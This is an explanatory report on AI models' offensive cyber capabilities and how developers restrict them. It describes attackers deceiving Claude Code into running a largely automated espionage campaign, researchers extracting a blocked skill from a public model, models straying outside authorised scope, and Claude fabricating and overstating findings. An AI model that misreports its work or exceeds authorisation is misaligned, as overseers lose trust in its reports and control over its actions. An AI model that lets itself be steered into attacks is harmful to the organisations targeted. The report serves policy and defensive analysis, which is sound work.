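# Why long-horizon planning, code execution and performance that scales with computing together make an AI model hazardous

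## The three capabilities, and what it means to restrict a model

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic, the American company that makes the Claude family of large language models, announced Claude Mythos Preview and said it would not put the model on general sale. A large language model is a program that has learned from a large amount of text to produce text, including computer code, and companies normally sell new ones to anyone who will pay. Anthropic instead provided this one to eleven large organisations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain software on which much else depends. It called the arrangement Project Glasswing and allowed the partners to use the model only for defensive security work.

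Anthropic's announcement, *Project Glasswing* (2026), attributes the restriction to the model's skill at finding and exploiting software flaws, which it ranks above that of all but the most skilled people. It warns that such skills will soon spread to developers who may take less care. General release would have to wait for safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous outputs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), the technical document that accompanied the model, attributes the decision "largely" to these cybersecurity skills and notes that the company's written safety policy had not required the restriction.

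Most of the evidence came from Anthropic's own researchers. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) repeated an experiment with known flaws in the Firefox browser. The company's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had turned the flaws into working attack programs twice in several hundred attempts, while Mythos Preview did so 181 times. The researchers wrote that nobody had explicitly trained the model to do this and that the ability followed from general improvements in "code, reasoning, and autonomy". If that is right, a developer who is only trying to make a model better at programming can also make it dangerous.

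Outsiders could check little of this at the time, because over 99% of the flaws were still unpatched and Anthropic would not describe them. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, compared the launch with OpenAI's decision in 2019 to hold back GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of disinformation and spam. The article said Anthropic's caution might be justified but also had "elements of a publicity stunt". The comparison fits the marketing better than the danger, because the maintainers of OpenBSD and Linux, two widely used operating systems, had already patched flaws that Mythos Preview found.

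### Planning, running code, and using more computing

The argument about which models to restrict depends mainly on three abilities: long-horizon planning, code execution, and performance that scales with computing. The phrase "code, reasoning, and autonomy" is too vague for deciding which models to restrict.

Long-horizon planning means keeping to a goal through many dependent steps and revising the plan when a step fails. For example, moving a very large program to a newer version of its programming language requires changes to thousands of files. A change in one file can break another, so whoever does the work must keep track of these effects and abandon approaches that fail. When Anthropic launched a later model, Claude Fable 5, in June 2026, it relayed a report from the payments company Stripe that the model had made such a change across 50 million lines of code in a day, while a whole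 team would have needed more than two months by hand. This is a customer's estimate in a sales announcement, but it illustrates the kind of task involved. Researchers measure this ability by the time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%.

Code execution means writing programs, running them on a real machine and reading the result. A model without it can still write code, but a person has to run the code and report what went wrong. A model with code execution can repair a faulty budgeting program alone by writing a fix, running the program's tests, seeing which ones fail and writing another fix. Running the program gives the model feedback on whether its guess about how the program behaves is right.

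A model's performance scales with computing if the model does better on a task when given more computing, without retraining. Computing is usually measured in tokens, the units of text (often fragments of words) that a model reads or writes. Companies also bill by the token. OpenAI charges developers $8 per million tokens that its GPT-6.2 Astra reads and $40 per million that it writes, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó GPT-6.2 y limitó su ayuda en ciberseguridad* (2026). A user can use more tokens by letting the model reason for longer, giving it more attempts, or running several copies side by side. Ten copies might each propose a repair to the budgeting program, and the user keeps one that passes the tests. Some products let the user choose how much the model reasons. *Claude Debuts Another Opus*, also from DeepLearning.AI, reported that Claude Opus 5 has five reasoning levels.

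Performance that scales with computing means that a finished model does better when a user turns up its effort setting. "Scaling" is also commonly used for something different, the improvement from one generation of models to the next. For example, Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2* reports that Claude Fable 5.1 scored 32.4% on FrontierCode 2.0, a set of hard programming tasks, and that its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 49.1% at the same effort setting.

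This distinction matters when deciding whether to release a model, because a developer can test the model beforehand, but users decide how much computing to spend on it afterwards, and a rich user may spend far more than the testers did. Prices also change. Mythos Preview cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million written. By late November 2026, Mythos 5.2 was available from $8 and $40, so the same budget bought about three times as many tokens.

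The abilities come together in an agent, a model run in a loop in which it acts, sees the result and acts again. The software that gives the model its tools, memory and instructions is called a scaffold. How much the scaffold helps varies by model and task. Earlier Claude models struggled to play the video game Pokémon FireRed even with helpful extra software, while Fable 5 finished it from screenshots alone. In another game, Slay the Spire, Anthropic found that a file for keeping notes improved Fable 5's play three times more than it improved the older Opus 4.8's. A better model may therefore need less support in one task and benefit more from it in another, which makes it hard to say how much of an agent's performance comes from the model.

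Carlini and colleagues used a simple scaffold. They put a piece of software on an isolated machine and used a one-paragraph prompt to ask Mythos Preview to look for a security flaw. The model read the code, identified a possible flaw, ran the software to check it, and repeated these steps as needed, while other copies of the model worked on other parts of the same software. Planning, running code and extra computing all contributed to the results, but we cannot tell from a set-up like this how much each contributed.

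### Misuse, and the vocabulary of attacks

A vulnerability is a software flaw that an attacker could use, and an exploit is a working program that uses it. Opus 4.6 was good at finding vulnerabilities but almost never managed to write an exploit, which shows that a model can have one skill without the other. To test a model's attacks without hurting anyone, testers often use a cyber range, which is a simulated computer network. Defenders need many of the same skills as attackers, for example to prove that a flaw is real and that a repair has worked. People in the field therefore call these abilities dual-use, and a blanket ban on security questions would hinder defenders too.

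Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than with the other means available, such as a search engine, a textbook or a hired expert. Measuring it requires a comparison, which a frightening demonstration alone does not provide. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked Mythos Preview for an exploit in the evening and had a complete, working one by morning. This strongly suggests uplift, but measuring it would require giving similar engineers the same task without the model.

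Misuse is the deliberate use of a model to cause harm, but a model can also do damage that nobody asked for. In a separate risk assessment of Mythos Preview, Anthropic considered the risk that a model with wide access inside an organisation would tamper with the organisation's systems or decisions of its own accord. Verma and Tkeshelashvili (2026), in *What Anthropic's Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk*, thought this risk was the more important lesson of the affair. They urged policymakers to ask what a highly capable model will do when it has a difficult goal, some autonomy and imperfectly enforced limits.

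The same three abilities plausibly contribute to both misuse and loss of control, but the remedies differ. Checking a customer's identity does not stop a model from doing more than it was authorized to do while working for an honest customer. The dispute over restricted access is mainly about misuse, and loss of control is relevant only where evidence about one danger also bears on the other.

### Ways of restricting a model

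Restricted access means offering a model, or some of its abilities, only to vetted users. Developers combine it with safeguards. They train the model to refuse harmful requests, use classifiers (separate AI systems that spot dangerous requests and stop the main model from answering), and monitor what customers do.

The most severe restriction is not to release a model at all. OpenAI did this with GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026. According to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026), the company was dissatisfied with how well the model did at "staying within scope and authorization"; misuse was not the stated reason. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra in November instead.

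Project Glasswing is a leading example of releasing an AI model only to vetted partners. It began with roughly 50 partners, and Anthropic added about 150 more from over 15 countries in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (June 2, 2026), requiring each to meet its security requirements. In the same announcement, Anthropic said that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would likely need the most advanced tools, and that it expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. If so, limiting release to partners does little more than allow time for repairs.

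A week later Anthropic began selling one model in two versions. Claude Fable 5 went on general sale with classifiers that passed most requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry to the weaker Opus 4.8. Claude Mythos 5, the same model without the cyber safeguards, went to the Glasswing partners. In the system card, Anthropic calls them "two configurations" of one model, which makes clear that they differ in what they are permitted to do. The timing is surprising, because on June 2 the company had written that neither it nor, to its knowledge, anyone else had yet developed the safeguards needed for general release. It probably went ahead by accepting less precise safeguards. It had wanted them to be both strong and precise, but it admitted that Fable 5's were stricter than ideal and caught harmless requests, though they intervened, on average, in fewer than 5% of sessions.

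A restricted version of a model is only as safe as its safeguards. Anthropic reported that outside testers found no general method of defeating Fable 5's safeguards in over 1,000 hours of bug-bounty testing, but that the UK government's AI Security Institute had made progress towards one in a brief first test. OpenAI took a similar risk in November with GPT-6.2 Astra, which it sells openly with tighter default limits despite rating its cyber risk as "Critical". Infobae reported that these limits make the new model less useful than GPT-6 Astra, even for security work that OpenAI permits.

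Identity checks make a model's restrictions depend partly on who is asking. OpenAI introduced its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026, with automated verification for individuals, and in April added higher tiers with a more permissive model, GPT-5.4-Cyber. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a move away from restricting what models can do and towards verifying who gets to use them. OpenAI's *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) sets out the three levels of access in place by May. Everyone got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards. Verified defenders got the same model with fewer refusals, for work such as reviewing code and analysing malicious software. A small group with stronger verification got GPT-5.5-Cyber, for jobs such as simulated attacks authorised by the system's owner. OpenAI trained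 GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse less and did not intend it to be significantly more capable than GPT-5.5.

Anthropic has moved the same way, and its verification programme has had three tiers since October 6. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) reported in June that the two companies were converging on "selective access" and so helping to decide which defenders get the best tools.

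A developer can also give people a model's output without giving them direct access to the model. Anthropic argued in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (August 2026) that the riskiest behaviour occurs when a user has direct access and can try to steer the model. Its Claude Security product therefore runs Mythos 5 in the background on a customer's own code and returns findings and suggested repairs, without letting the customer prompt the model.

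All these arrangements depend on the developer withholding the model's weights, or parameters, which are the numbers produced by training. Anyone with a copy of the weights can run the model on their own machines, and anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model. After the June launch, the US government issued an export-control directive to suspend all access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic cut off its customers and later, with the government's approval, restored Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations. If the weights had been public, the directive could not have recalled copies already on other people's computers. Withholding weights does not fully protect a model's capabilities, because a rival can train its own model on a better model's answers, a practice known as distillation. Anthropic says it has caught large-scale attempts at this, and Fable 5 has classifiers to detect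 them.

### What should decide

In its April decision, Anthropic gave a single skill as its reason for the restriction, traced that skill to general abilities, and responded by choosing who could use the model. The decision therefore does not settle what should trigger a restriction, and people who favor different rules can each cite part of it.

One view is that the decision to restrict a model should depend on whether it combines all three capabilities, because a model that can plan over many steps, run code and perform better with more computing power is more dangerous than the three abilities taken separately would suggest.

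Another view is that developers and governments should test directly for each dangerous skill, such as writing exploits or helping to make a pathogen, and restrict any model that has one, whatever its general abilities.

The remaining view is that restrictions should apply to the tools an agent can reach and the people who use it, rather than to the model, and that possible targets should be better defended.

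## The case that the combination makes the hazard

The main real-world evidence for judging models by their combination of abilities is an espionage campaign that Anthropic detected in mid-September 2025. Anthropic attributes it with high confidence to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002.

### The GTG-1002 campaign

Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes how the group used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, against roughly 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies in several countries. The attackers deceived the model about the purpose of the work and broke into a handful of their targets. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it found them and warning the affected organisations.

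Anthropic estimates the model did 80 to 90% of the hands-on work. People chose the targets, built the scaffold, and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign. They decided when to move from exploring a network to attacking it, whether to use stolen passwords to go further, and what data to take. In one example, the model spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, and a person spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving the work. In another, the model spent two to six hours extracting and sorting data, and a person spent five to twenty minutes. In an operation Anthropic had identified only that June, people had still directed the work throughout.

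The 80 to 90% figure is a share of effort, which Anthropic inferred from the volume and pace of requests. It does not measure how much of the difficulty the model handled. Choosing targets and building the scaffold may take little of the time but require much of the expertise.

In a shorter account on its website, Anthropic attributes the attack to three features of AI models that had barely existed a year earlier. "Intelligence" is the ability to follow complex instructions and understand context, and specific skills such as programming. "Agency" is the ability to run in a loop, link tasks together and make decisions with only occasional human input. "Tools" are software that a model can operate, which in an attack might include network scanners. Anthropic writes that each phase of the attack "required all three".

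This list only partly matches the combination of planning, code execution and scaling with computing. Agency roughly corresponds to long-horizon planning, and tools include running code along with much else. More computing is not on the list, although the attackers used a good deal of it. Groups of Claude instances worked on several targets at once and at the peak made thousands of requests, often several per second. Anthropic first reported "thousands of requests per second" and corrected it the next day. No human hacker could keep up with the corrected rate either, but the error exaggerated the only detail relevant to scaling. GTG-1002 is therefore better evidence about planning and tools than about extra computing.

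The word "required" is also too strong. States ran espionage campaigns long before language models existed, so people can do everything the model did here. If Anthropic's account is right, the campaign used all three features and needed far less human labour because of them. But we can't tell from a single case with no comparison whether it would have failed without one of them.

It is also unclear how much of the planning came from the model. Anthropic reports that the attackers' scaffold tracked each attack's progress, moved it from phase to phase and collected results from separate sessions, but also that Claude maintained the context of an operation over several days. This matters for the combination view because a rule that restricts models for their planning ability would not cover planning that an attacker can write into a scaffold.

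The attackers relied overwhelmingly on freely available security software, and most of their own programming went into connecting it to Claude. Anthropic concludes that attack capability increasingly comes from coordinating common resources, with less need for technical innovation. If anything supports the combination view, I think this does, because a test of whether a model can invent a new attack might rate as safe a model that can run old ones against 30 organisations at once.

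Anthropic supplied this evidence but did not adopt the rule that it seems to favour. The company banned accounts, improved its classifiers and developed new detection methods, but kept selling models that have all three features. It argued that defenders need the same abilities, and its own investigators had used Claude extensively to analyse the data from the case. Restricting the combination would also limit defenders, because the same combination is what makes an agent useful.

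Many security specialists doubted the account, and The Stack, a technology news site, collected their complaints. A specialist who writes under the name djnn objected that readers could verify very little of it. Anthropic had not named the tools or published any indicators of compromise, the digital traces that other organisations could use to recognise the same attackers. The Grugq, a well-known security researcher, asked why Chinese hackers would need an American model if China was doing so well in AI. Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist at the time, accused Anthropic of using "dubious studies" to get open-source models regulated out of existence. The Stack also recalled that in 2024 Anthropic's head of security had backed away from a claim about an earlier model's skill at finding flaws, after a researcher showed that the model had apparently imagined one.

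heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack* reported similar criticism. Daniel Card, a security researcher, called the announcement "a marketing stunt", and Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, doubted that attackers could get models to do what nobody else can.

The missing indicators justify caution about the details, but they are not evidence that the attack did not happen. A month earlier, the security company Volexity had published a report, with technical indicators, on another group with suspected links to China. Volexity concluded with high confidence that the group used language models, partly because some of its decisions made no sense. This independently supports the claim that such groups use models, but Anthropic is the only source for the 80 to 90% figure.

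A researcher at Huntress Labs found it interesting that attackers were automating "the boring stuff". This largely fits the view that the combination makes the hazard, because an agent that does routine work persistently, on many targets at once, can be dangerous without doing anything clever.

Better evidence about what models can do came in April 2026, when the UK government's AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks if testers directed it to and gave it network access. Two years earlier, the best models could barely complete beginner-level tasks. This result cannot confirm what happened in September 2025 with an older model, but it makes it hard to argue that no model can do this kind of work.

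Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. According to CyberScoop, a cybersecurity news site, these included a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organisations and the production of exploits by a group of Chinese undergraduates. CyberScoop summarises Anthropic as concluding that AI has removed the skill advantage that state-sponsored hackers had over lone criminals. That would be a large uplift, though the evidence again comes from the company whose models the attackers used.

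### From general abilities to a dangerous skill

GTG-1002 suggests that attackers may not need much special skill from a model. Mythos Preview does have special skill in writing exploits, which Carlini and colleagues trace to general improvements that they say also made it better at repairing flaws. In announcing Project Glasswing, Anthropic likewise attributed the model's cyber capabilities to "strong agentic coding and reasoning skills".

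If this is right, a government that watches only for the dangerous skill may notice it late, because the abilities that produce it have been growing for some time. However, this is Anthropic's statement about its own training, in which it does not mention extra computing, and it has not published an experiment that separates the contributions of code, reasoning and autonomy. Testers can also measure a skill directly even if it grew out of general abilities, so the argument supports using the combination as an early warning more than as the threshold for restriction.

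Anthropic's researchers have since written that their greatest concern was that Mythos Preview could both turn flaws into the building blocks of an attack and assemble those blocks into a complete one (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits*). Assembling an attack is long-horizon planning applied to exploits, because the model must pursue a distant goal through steps that each work only if the previous one did.

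Anthropic found a similar pattern when it compared the misuse it had observed with ATT&CK, a catalogue that security professionals use to classify attackers' techniques. All 13,873 observations of malicious activity fitted an ATT&CK category. The highest-risk attackers stood out for behaviour such as having an AI run an attack from start to finish or change course in real time. The catalogue had no entries for this behaviour, so a checklist of individual techniques would not have separated these attackers from the others.

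Some testers define what they are testing as a combination of abilities. Shanghai AI Lab's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) says that an autonomous cyberattack requires a model to use its own reasoning, planning and code generation to get from analysing a vulnerability to producing a working exploit. A model that lacked any of the three would fail. The definition stops at a working exploit, so it covers much less than the GTG-1002 campaign. It also leaves out extra computing, and it includes generating code but not running it, although a model that cannot run its exploit has no good way of knowing that it works.

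The lab finished testing 18 models in July 2025. None crossed its "yellow line" for cyberattacks, the level at which it recommends stronger safeguards and controlled deployment. Its tests of general ability show that a model can be good at programming but weak as an agent. QwQ-32b, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 90.0 on LiveCodeBench, a programming test, and OpenAI's o4-mini scored 91.8. On GAIA, which tests multi-step tasks with tools, QwQ-32b scored 8.5 and o4-mini scored 61.2. A rule based only on programming scores would have treated these two models alike.

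Anthropic detected GTG-1002 about two months after the lab finished testing. Claude Sonnet 4 was among the 18 models tested, so the lab had tested at least a close relative of the model the attackers used. Perhaps its tests understated what a model can do with a good scaffold, or the campaign required less skill than the tests did. Either explanation would be a reason not to rely on a skill test alone.

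### A model of steps and retries

A simple calculation, made for this report with invented numbers, shows why the three abilities might achieve more together than separately.

If a task has n steps that must all succeed, and the model succeeds at each step with probability p, then a run succeeds with probability P = pⁿ. With 32 steps and p = 0.8, P is 0.8³², or about 0.08%. The model would fail at the whole task about 1,260 times for each success, even though it usually succeeds at each step.

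Now suppose the user pays for k independent runs and needs only one to succeed. The chance of at least one success is 1 − (1 − P)ᵏ. For 100 runs this is 7.6%, almost a hundred times the chance for a single run but still low.

Running code helps within each run by letting the model check its steps and retry those that fail. If the model can see whether a step worked and has up to r tries at it, the step fails only when every try fails, so its chance of success rises from p to 1 − (1 − p)ʳ. With three tries, a step's chance of success rises from 0.8 to 0.992, and a single run of 32 steps succeeds 77% of the time. Most steps work the first time, so a complete run takes only about 40 tries. By contrast, 100 unchecked runs take 3,200 tries, and an attacker would need almost 1,900 such runs to reach a 77% chance of success.

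With 100 runs and three checked tries per step, success is nearly certain. In fact, three runs would be enough for 99%.

Long-horizon planning determines whether any of this helps. If a model can keep to a goal for only ten steps, it has no chance of succeeding at the eleventh, however many tries or runs the user pays for. But this applies only to a model working alone. GTG-1002's operators stepped in at least four times. Four interventions can split a 32-step task into five stretches of six or seven steps, each short enough for a model limited to ten. A person or a scaffold can therefore supply some of the missing planning, though this takes time and expertise.

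The benefit of combining the abilities depends heavily on how reliable the model is at each step. The table gives the chance of completing 32 steps.

| Success per step | One run | 100 runs | One run, three checked tries per step | 100 runs, three checked tries per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | almost 0 | almost 0 | 1.4% | 75% |
| 0.8 | 0.08% | 7.6% | 77% | almost 100% |
| 0.95 | 19% | almost 100% | 99.6% | almost 100% |

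When the model's success rate per step is 0.5, extra runs alone achieve almost nothing and checked tries alone achieve very little, but together they succeed three times in four. At 0.95, either one is enough. So the combination matters most when a task is long relative to the model's reliability. A better model may not need all of it for the same task, but can need it again for a longer one. With 200 steps, 100 unchecked runs at 0.95 succeed only 0.35% of the time.

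The table also shows how a general improvement can look like a sudden new skill. Raising reliability from 0.8 to 0.95 makes a single run about 240 times as likely to succeed. This may partly explain why Mythos Preview wrote so many more Firefox exploits than its predecessor, though there may be other explanations.

The abilities also overlap. Every retry uses tokens, so checking an attempt and trying again is one way to use more computing, and the agent can run code to find out where to use it. Extra runs also need some kind of check to identify which ones succeeded.

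### Where the arithmetic can go wrong

The formulas assume that tries are independent, but a model that fails at a step because it lacks some knowledge will probably fail again for the same reason. In the extreme case, a model always succeeds at 80% of the kinds of step it might meet and never succeeds at the rest. Retries and extra runs then don't help, and its chance of completing 32 randomly chosen steps stays at 0.08%.

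There are signs of such dependence in real tests, which suggest that a hundred copies of one model are more like one hacker making a hundred attempts than a hundred different hackers. When Anthropic gave Mythos Preview a collection of Firefox crashes to exploit, almost every successful run relied on the same two flaws. Carlini and colleagues assigned different files to different copies of the model, partly to avoid finding the same flaw hundreds of times.

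Dependence can also help an attacker. Suppose half of the runs take an approach in which each step succeeds 95% of the time, and the other half take one in which each step succeeds 65% of the time. The average is still 80%, but now about one run in ten succeeds.

The arithmetic also assumes that checks are reliable. In the GTG-1002 campaign, Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally fabricated them. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the operators had to verify its results. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. Over a long task, if the check wrongly passes one failure in ten and each of those mistakes ruins the run, the 77% chance of success falls to 38%. If the check passes half of the failures, the chance falls to 2%.

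Some software flaws are unusually easy to check. For mistakes in how a program handles memory, Carlini and colleagues could use an existing tool that they say separates real flaws from imagined ones perfectly. They sent 112 reports from the older Opus 4.6 to the makers of Firefox, and all were genuine. A laboratory procedure or an attempt to persuade voters can't be checked as quickly or with as much certainty, so retrying would probably help less there.

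Finally, the arithmetic holds only if the target does not react to failures. If each failed try instead has a 10% chance of raising an alarm that shuts the attacker out for good, one run with three checked tries per step succeeds 38% of the time. Extra runs barely help, because an alarm in one run ends all the others. Even unlimited runs would raise the chance only to 43%.

The outside tests that Anthropic reported for Mythos Preview mostly avoided this problem. The cyber ranges lacked defensive tools that real networks often have, and Anthropic limited its conclusion to small company networks with weak security, little monitoring and slow responses. GTG-1002 did provoke a reaction, but the one we know about came from the model's supplier, Anthropic, which eventually detected the campaign because of its sustained activity.

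But an alarm at one organisation does not necessarily protect the next. If an attacker has a 10% chance of getting into each of 30 organisations, and the organisations do not warn one another, the chance of getting into at least one is 96%, and the average number of successes is three. GTG-1002 attacked about 30 organisations and got into a handful.

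## The case for judging one dangerous skill

People who would judge models by a single dangerous skill argue that if every good work assistant combines long-horizon planning, code execution and performance that scales with computing, testing for that combination cannot separate dangerous models from useful ones. A company that buys an AI programming assistant wants it to keep to a long task, run the code it writes and do better when given more computing. The hacking group GTG-1002 wanted the same things from Claude Code.

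### The bottleneck argument

Much of a cyberattack or a weapons project is work that many people can do, such as searching documents, writing ordinary programs and keeping records. A few steps need a rare skill, such as writing an exploit for well-defended software or making a biological weapon. These steps are the bottleneck, because an attacker who lacks the skill fails however well the rest goes. On this view, a model is dangerous to the extent that it supplies the scarce skill, so developers should test for that skill, block it, and leave the model's other abilities available.

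Suppose one step of the 32-step task from the earlier calculation needs a scarce skill and the other 31 are ordinary. With three checked tries at each step, the model completes all 31 ordinary steps 78% of the time. If it manages the scarce step only 1% of the time, it completes the whole task 0.78% of the time. Making the ordinary steps perfect would raise this to just 1%, while a 50% success rate on the scarce step would raise it to 39%. Blocking the scarce step would stop the attack without affecting customers who need only the ordinary ones.

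Anthropic justified Claude Fable 5's safeguards similarly, by the uplift from information or advice that an attacker could not get elsewhere. This reasoning omits most of what GTG-1002 gained, which was labour. If working hours were the group's bottleneck, then planning, running code and working in many copies relieved it. The bottleneck depends on the attacker, since a state espionage group may lack labour while a lone amateur lacks expertise.

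The argument must also account for skills that a model has but rarely shows. If a model succeeds at the scarce step once in 100 tries and can tell when it has succeeded, 100 tries give it a 63% chance of at least one success. Claude Opus 4.6 was about that unreliable, producing two Firefox exploits in several hundred attempts. A tester who gave it ten attempts would probably have concluded that it could not produce one, while an attacker who kept trying would have found that it could. Testers who look for one skill therefore still need to consider how much computing an attacker might buy.

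### One model in two versions

Anthropic's launch of Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on June 9, 2026, comes close to a pure case of judging a model by one dangerous skill. The two are the same model under different safeguards. Anthropic said that both could work alone for longer than any earlier Claude model, and that Fable 5's lead over Anthropic's other models grew with the length and complexity of the task. TechSpot also reported that both could run "unattended" for longer. Anthropic thus sold the general public its strongest long-horizon planning and code execution yet, but reserved the model's hacking ability for vetted partners.

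A test of the combination would have to give both versions the same result, at least on tasks that the safeguards don't affect. Restricting both would take Fable 5 away from the public, while releasing both would let anyone buy Mythos 5. Only a test of the blocked skills can give the two versions different results.

According to Anthropic, the great majority of Fable 5 sessions never triggered the safeguards, and in those sessions the model performed effectively as well as Mythos 5. Those sessions are a rough measure of how much ordinary use a ban on the combination would have prevented. They do not show how much misuse the safeguards caught, because a session in which the safeguards missed an attack would also be counted among them.

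Judging a model skill by skill also allows distinctions that a rule about general abilities cannot make. Anthropic planned to give selected biomedical researchers a version of Fable 5 that dropped the biology and chemistry safeguards but kept the cyber safeguards. A laboratory working on new medicines could then use the model's biology skills without also receiving a hacking tool.

In practice, though, Anthropic blocked much more than one scarce skill. Its cyber classifiers cover exploit writing and what it calls "agentic hacking", or carrying out several parts of an attack. With the classifiers on, Fable 5 made no progress on Anthropic's tests of such work, although the testers did not try to evade the classifiers. Blocking agentic hacking partly answers the objection based on GTG-1002, whose campaign depended on joining routine steps together. But joining the steps of an attack is long-horizon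 planning used for harm, so anyone who counts it as a dangerous skill has accepted part of the combination view, at least for cyberattacks.

The biology safeguards are broader still. Anthropic had previously blocked a narrow selection of requests related to biological weapons, but it was no longer sure this was enough, so it extended the block to most biology and chemistry requests. In one test behind this decision, Mythos-class models predicted a property of a virus used in gene therapy better than specialised protein models did, although nobody had explicitly trained them for the task. A developer who works from a list of dangerous skills therefore has to keep checking for new ones that nobody intended.

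Anthropic uses the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 to answer blocked requests. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) explained that Opus 4.8 lacks the reasoning ability to complete the high-risk requests. Anthropic therefore judges which requests are risky by their topic, and relies on the model's lower general ability to make the answers safe.

### OpenAI's separate cyber models

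OpenAI trains separate models for security work. In August 2026 it released GPT-5.6-Cyber, built on its general model GPT-5.6 Sol, through a programme called Daybreak. The programme's Daybreak Blue level gives approved defenders the general model with fewer safeguards, and its Daybreak Red level gives them the cyber models for work such as building exploits and simulating attacks.

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often each model completed requests for advanced security work in an internal test. GPT-5.6-Cyber completed 95.0% of them, while the general model available to the public completed 1.5%. The version for Daybreak Blue customers completed only 2.0%. It runs without the outer layer of safeguards, which screens requests, but OpenAI had also trained the model itself to refuse.

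The two models differed much less in skill than in refusals. The general model beat GPT-5.6-Cyber on a test of finding and reporting flaws, a result OpenAI attributes to the cyber model's shorter reports. The general model also did better on one of two tests of exploit development, under the standard limit on steps. So OpenAI was already selling the public a model with much of the dangerous skill, and relied on refusals to keep customers from using that skill.

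GPT-6 Cyber, a version of the general model GPT-6 Astra, followed on November 5. OpenAI's *GPT‑6 Cyber* says the model was trained to find exploitable flaws and confirm them while staying within the scope that researchers set. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026), OpenAI said the model outperformed Astra on most cyber tasks, even those Astra did not refuse. On ExploitGym, a test of turning known flaws into working exploits, GPT-6 Cyber scored 48.5%, against 32.1% for GPT-5.6-Cyber.

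Shao (2026), in *OpenAI debuts new cybersecurity-focused AI model amid growing alarm*, reported that OpenAI's researchers used the model to find 81 previously unknown, high-severity flaws in Firefox. They also developed working exploits for 948 flaws in the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system, 588 of them previously unknown. That was more than five times as many as in a July study with GPT-5.6 Sol. Only selected customers at the Daybreak Red level could use the model at first, and the rest of that level were to get access within weeks.

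These figures come from OpenAI, and IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams* cautioned that independent verification was limited. The Firefox result has some outside support because Mozilla, which makes the browser, rated the flaws' severity and has released fixes for many of them.

OpenAI decides how to treat these models by testing the skill directly. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* noted that the previous cyber model had been rated only "High". But GPT-6 Astra had also reached "Critical". OpenAI still sold Astra widely, though the rating led the company to hold back part of what the model could do. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reported that the company did not make all of Astra's cyber abilities equally accessible.

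Google similarly offers vetted defenders its Gemini 4 Argon model without the cyber safeguards, Shao reported. Three leading developers thus sell models that combine all three capabilities but restrict access to the dangerous skill. Their choice shows that such a rule is workable, though a company selling a powerful general model would probably prefer this rule whether or not it was the safest.

The Linux result also makes it harder to separate the skill from the computing used. The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers* (2026), relaying a report by TechCrunch, put the cost of the search at $1.2 million, or roughly $1,270 for each of the 948 flaws. An attacker may need only one flaw, so the cost offers little protection. But someone who tested the model on a small budget would have seen far less of what it can do.

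The same article reported that some security researchers think the limits on Daybreak Blue put them at a disadvantage, because attackers can use open-weight models with the safeguards removed. The 2.0% completion rate gives some support to their complaint for advanced work such as exploit development. OpenAI can move more of them to Daybreak Red, but it has to judge the honesty of each person it admits. In OpenAI's tests, GPT-6 Cyber strayed outside its permitted scope in 0.07% of runs without special instructions, compared with 5.51% for its predecessor, but this improvement does not solve the problem because a dishonest customer could define the scope to include the victim.

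### The June 2026 suspension

On Friday, June 12, three days after Fable 5 went on sale, the US government applied export controls to both Fable 5 and Mythos 5. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the government acted because it had learned that Amazon researchers had found a way to get a blocked cyber skill out of Fable 5, the public model.

The order barred access by foreign nationals, whether inside or outside the United States. It took effect immediately, and because Anthropic had no reliable way to check customers' nationality in real time, the company suspended both models for everyone. On June 26 the government approved the return of Mythos 5 to a set of US organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* described as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the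 controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned worldwide on July 1. Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back first, presumably because the government knew who would use it.

Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases. That figure covers only one known technique, so it is weak evidence of how well the classifier would block unreported ones. Researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the US Department of Commerce, tested both the old and the new safeguards. Anthropic says they agreed that the safeguards were "extraordinarily strong".

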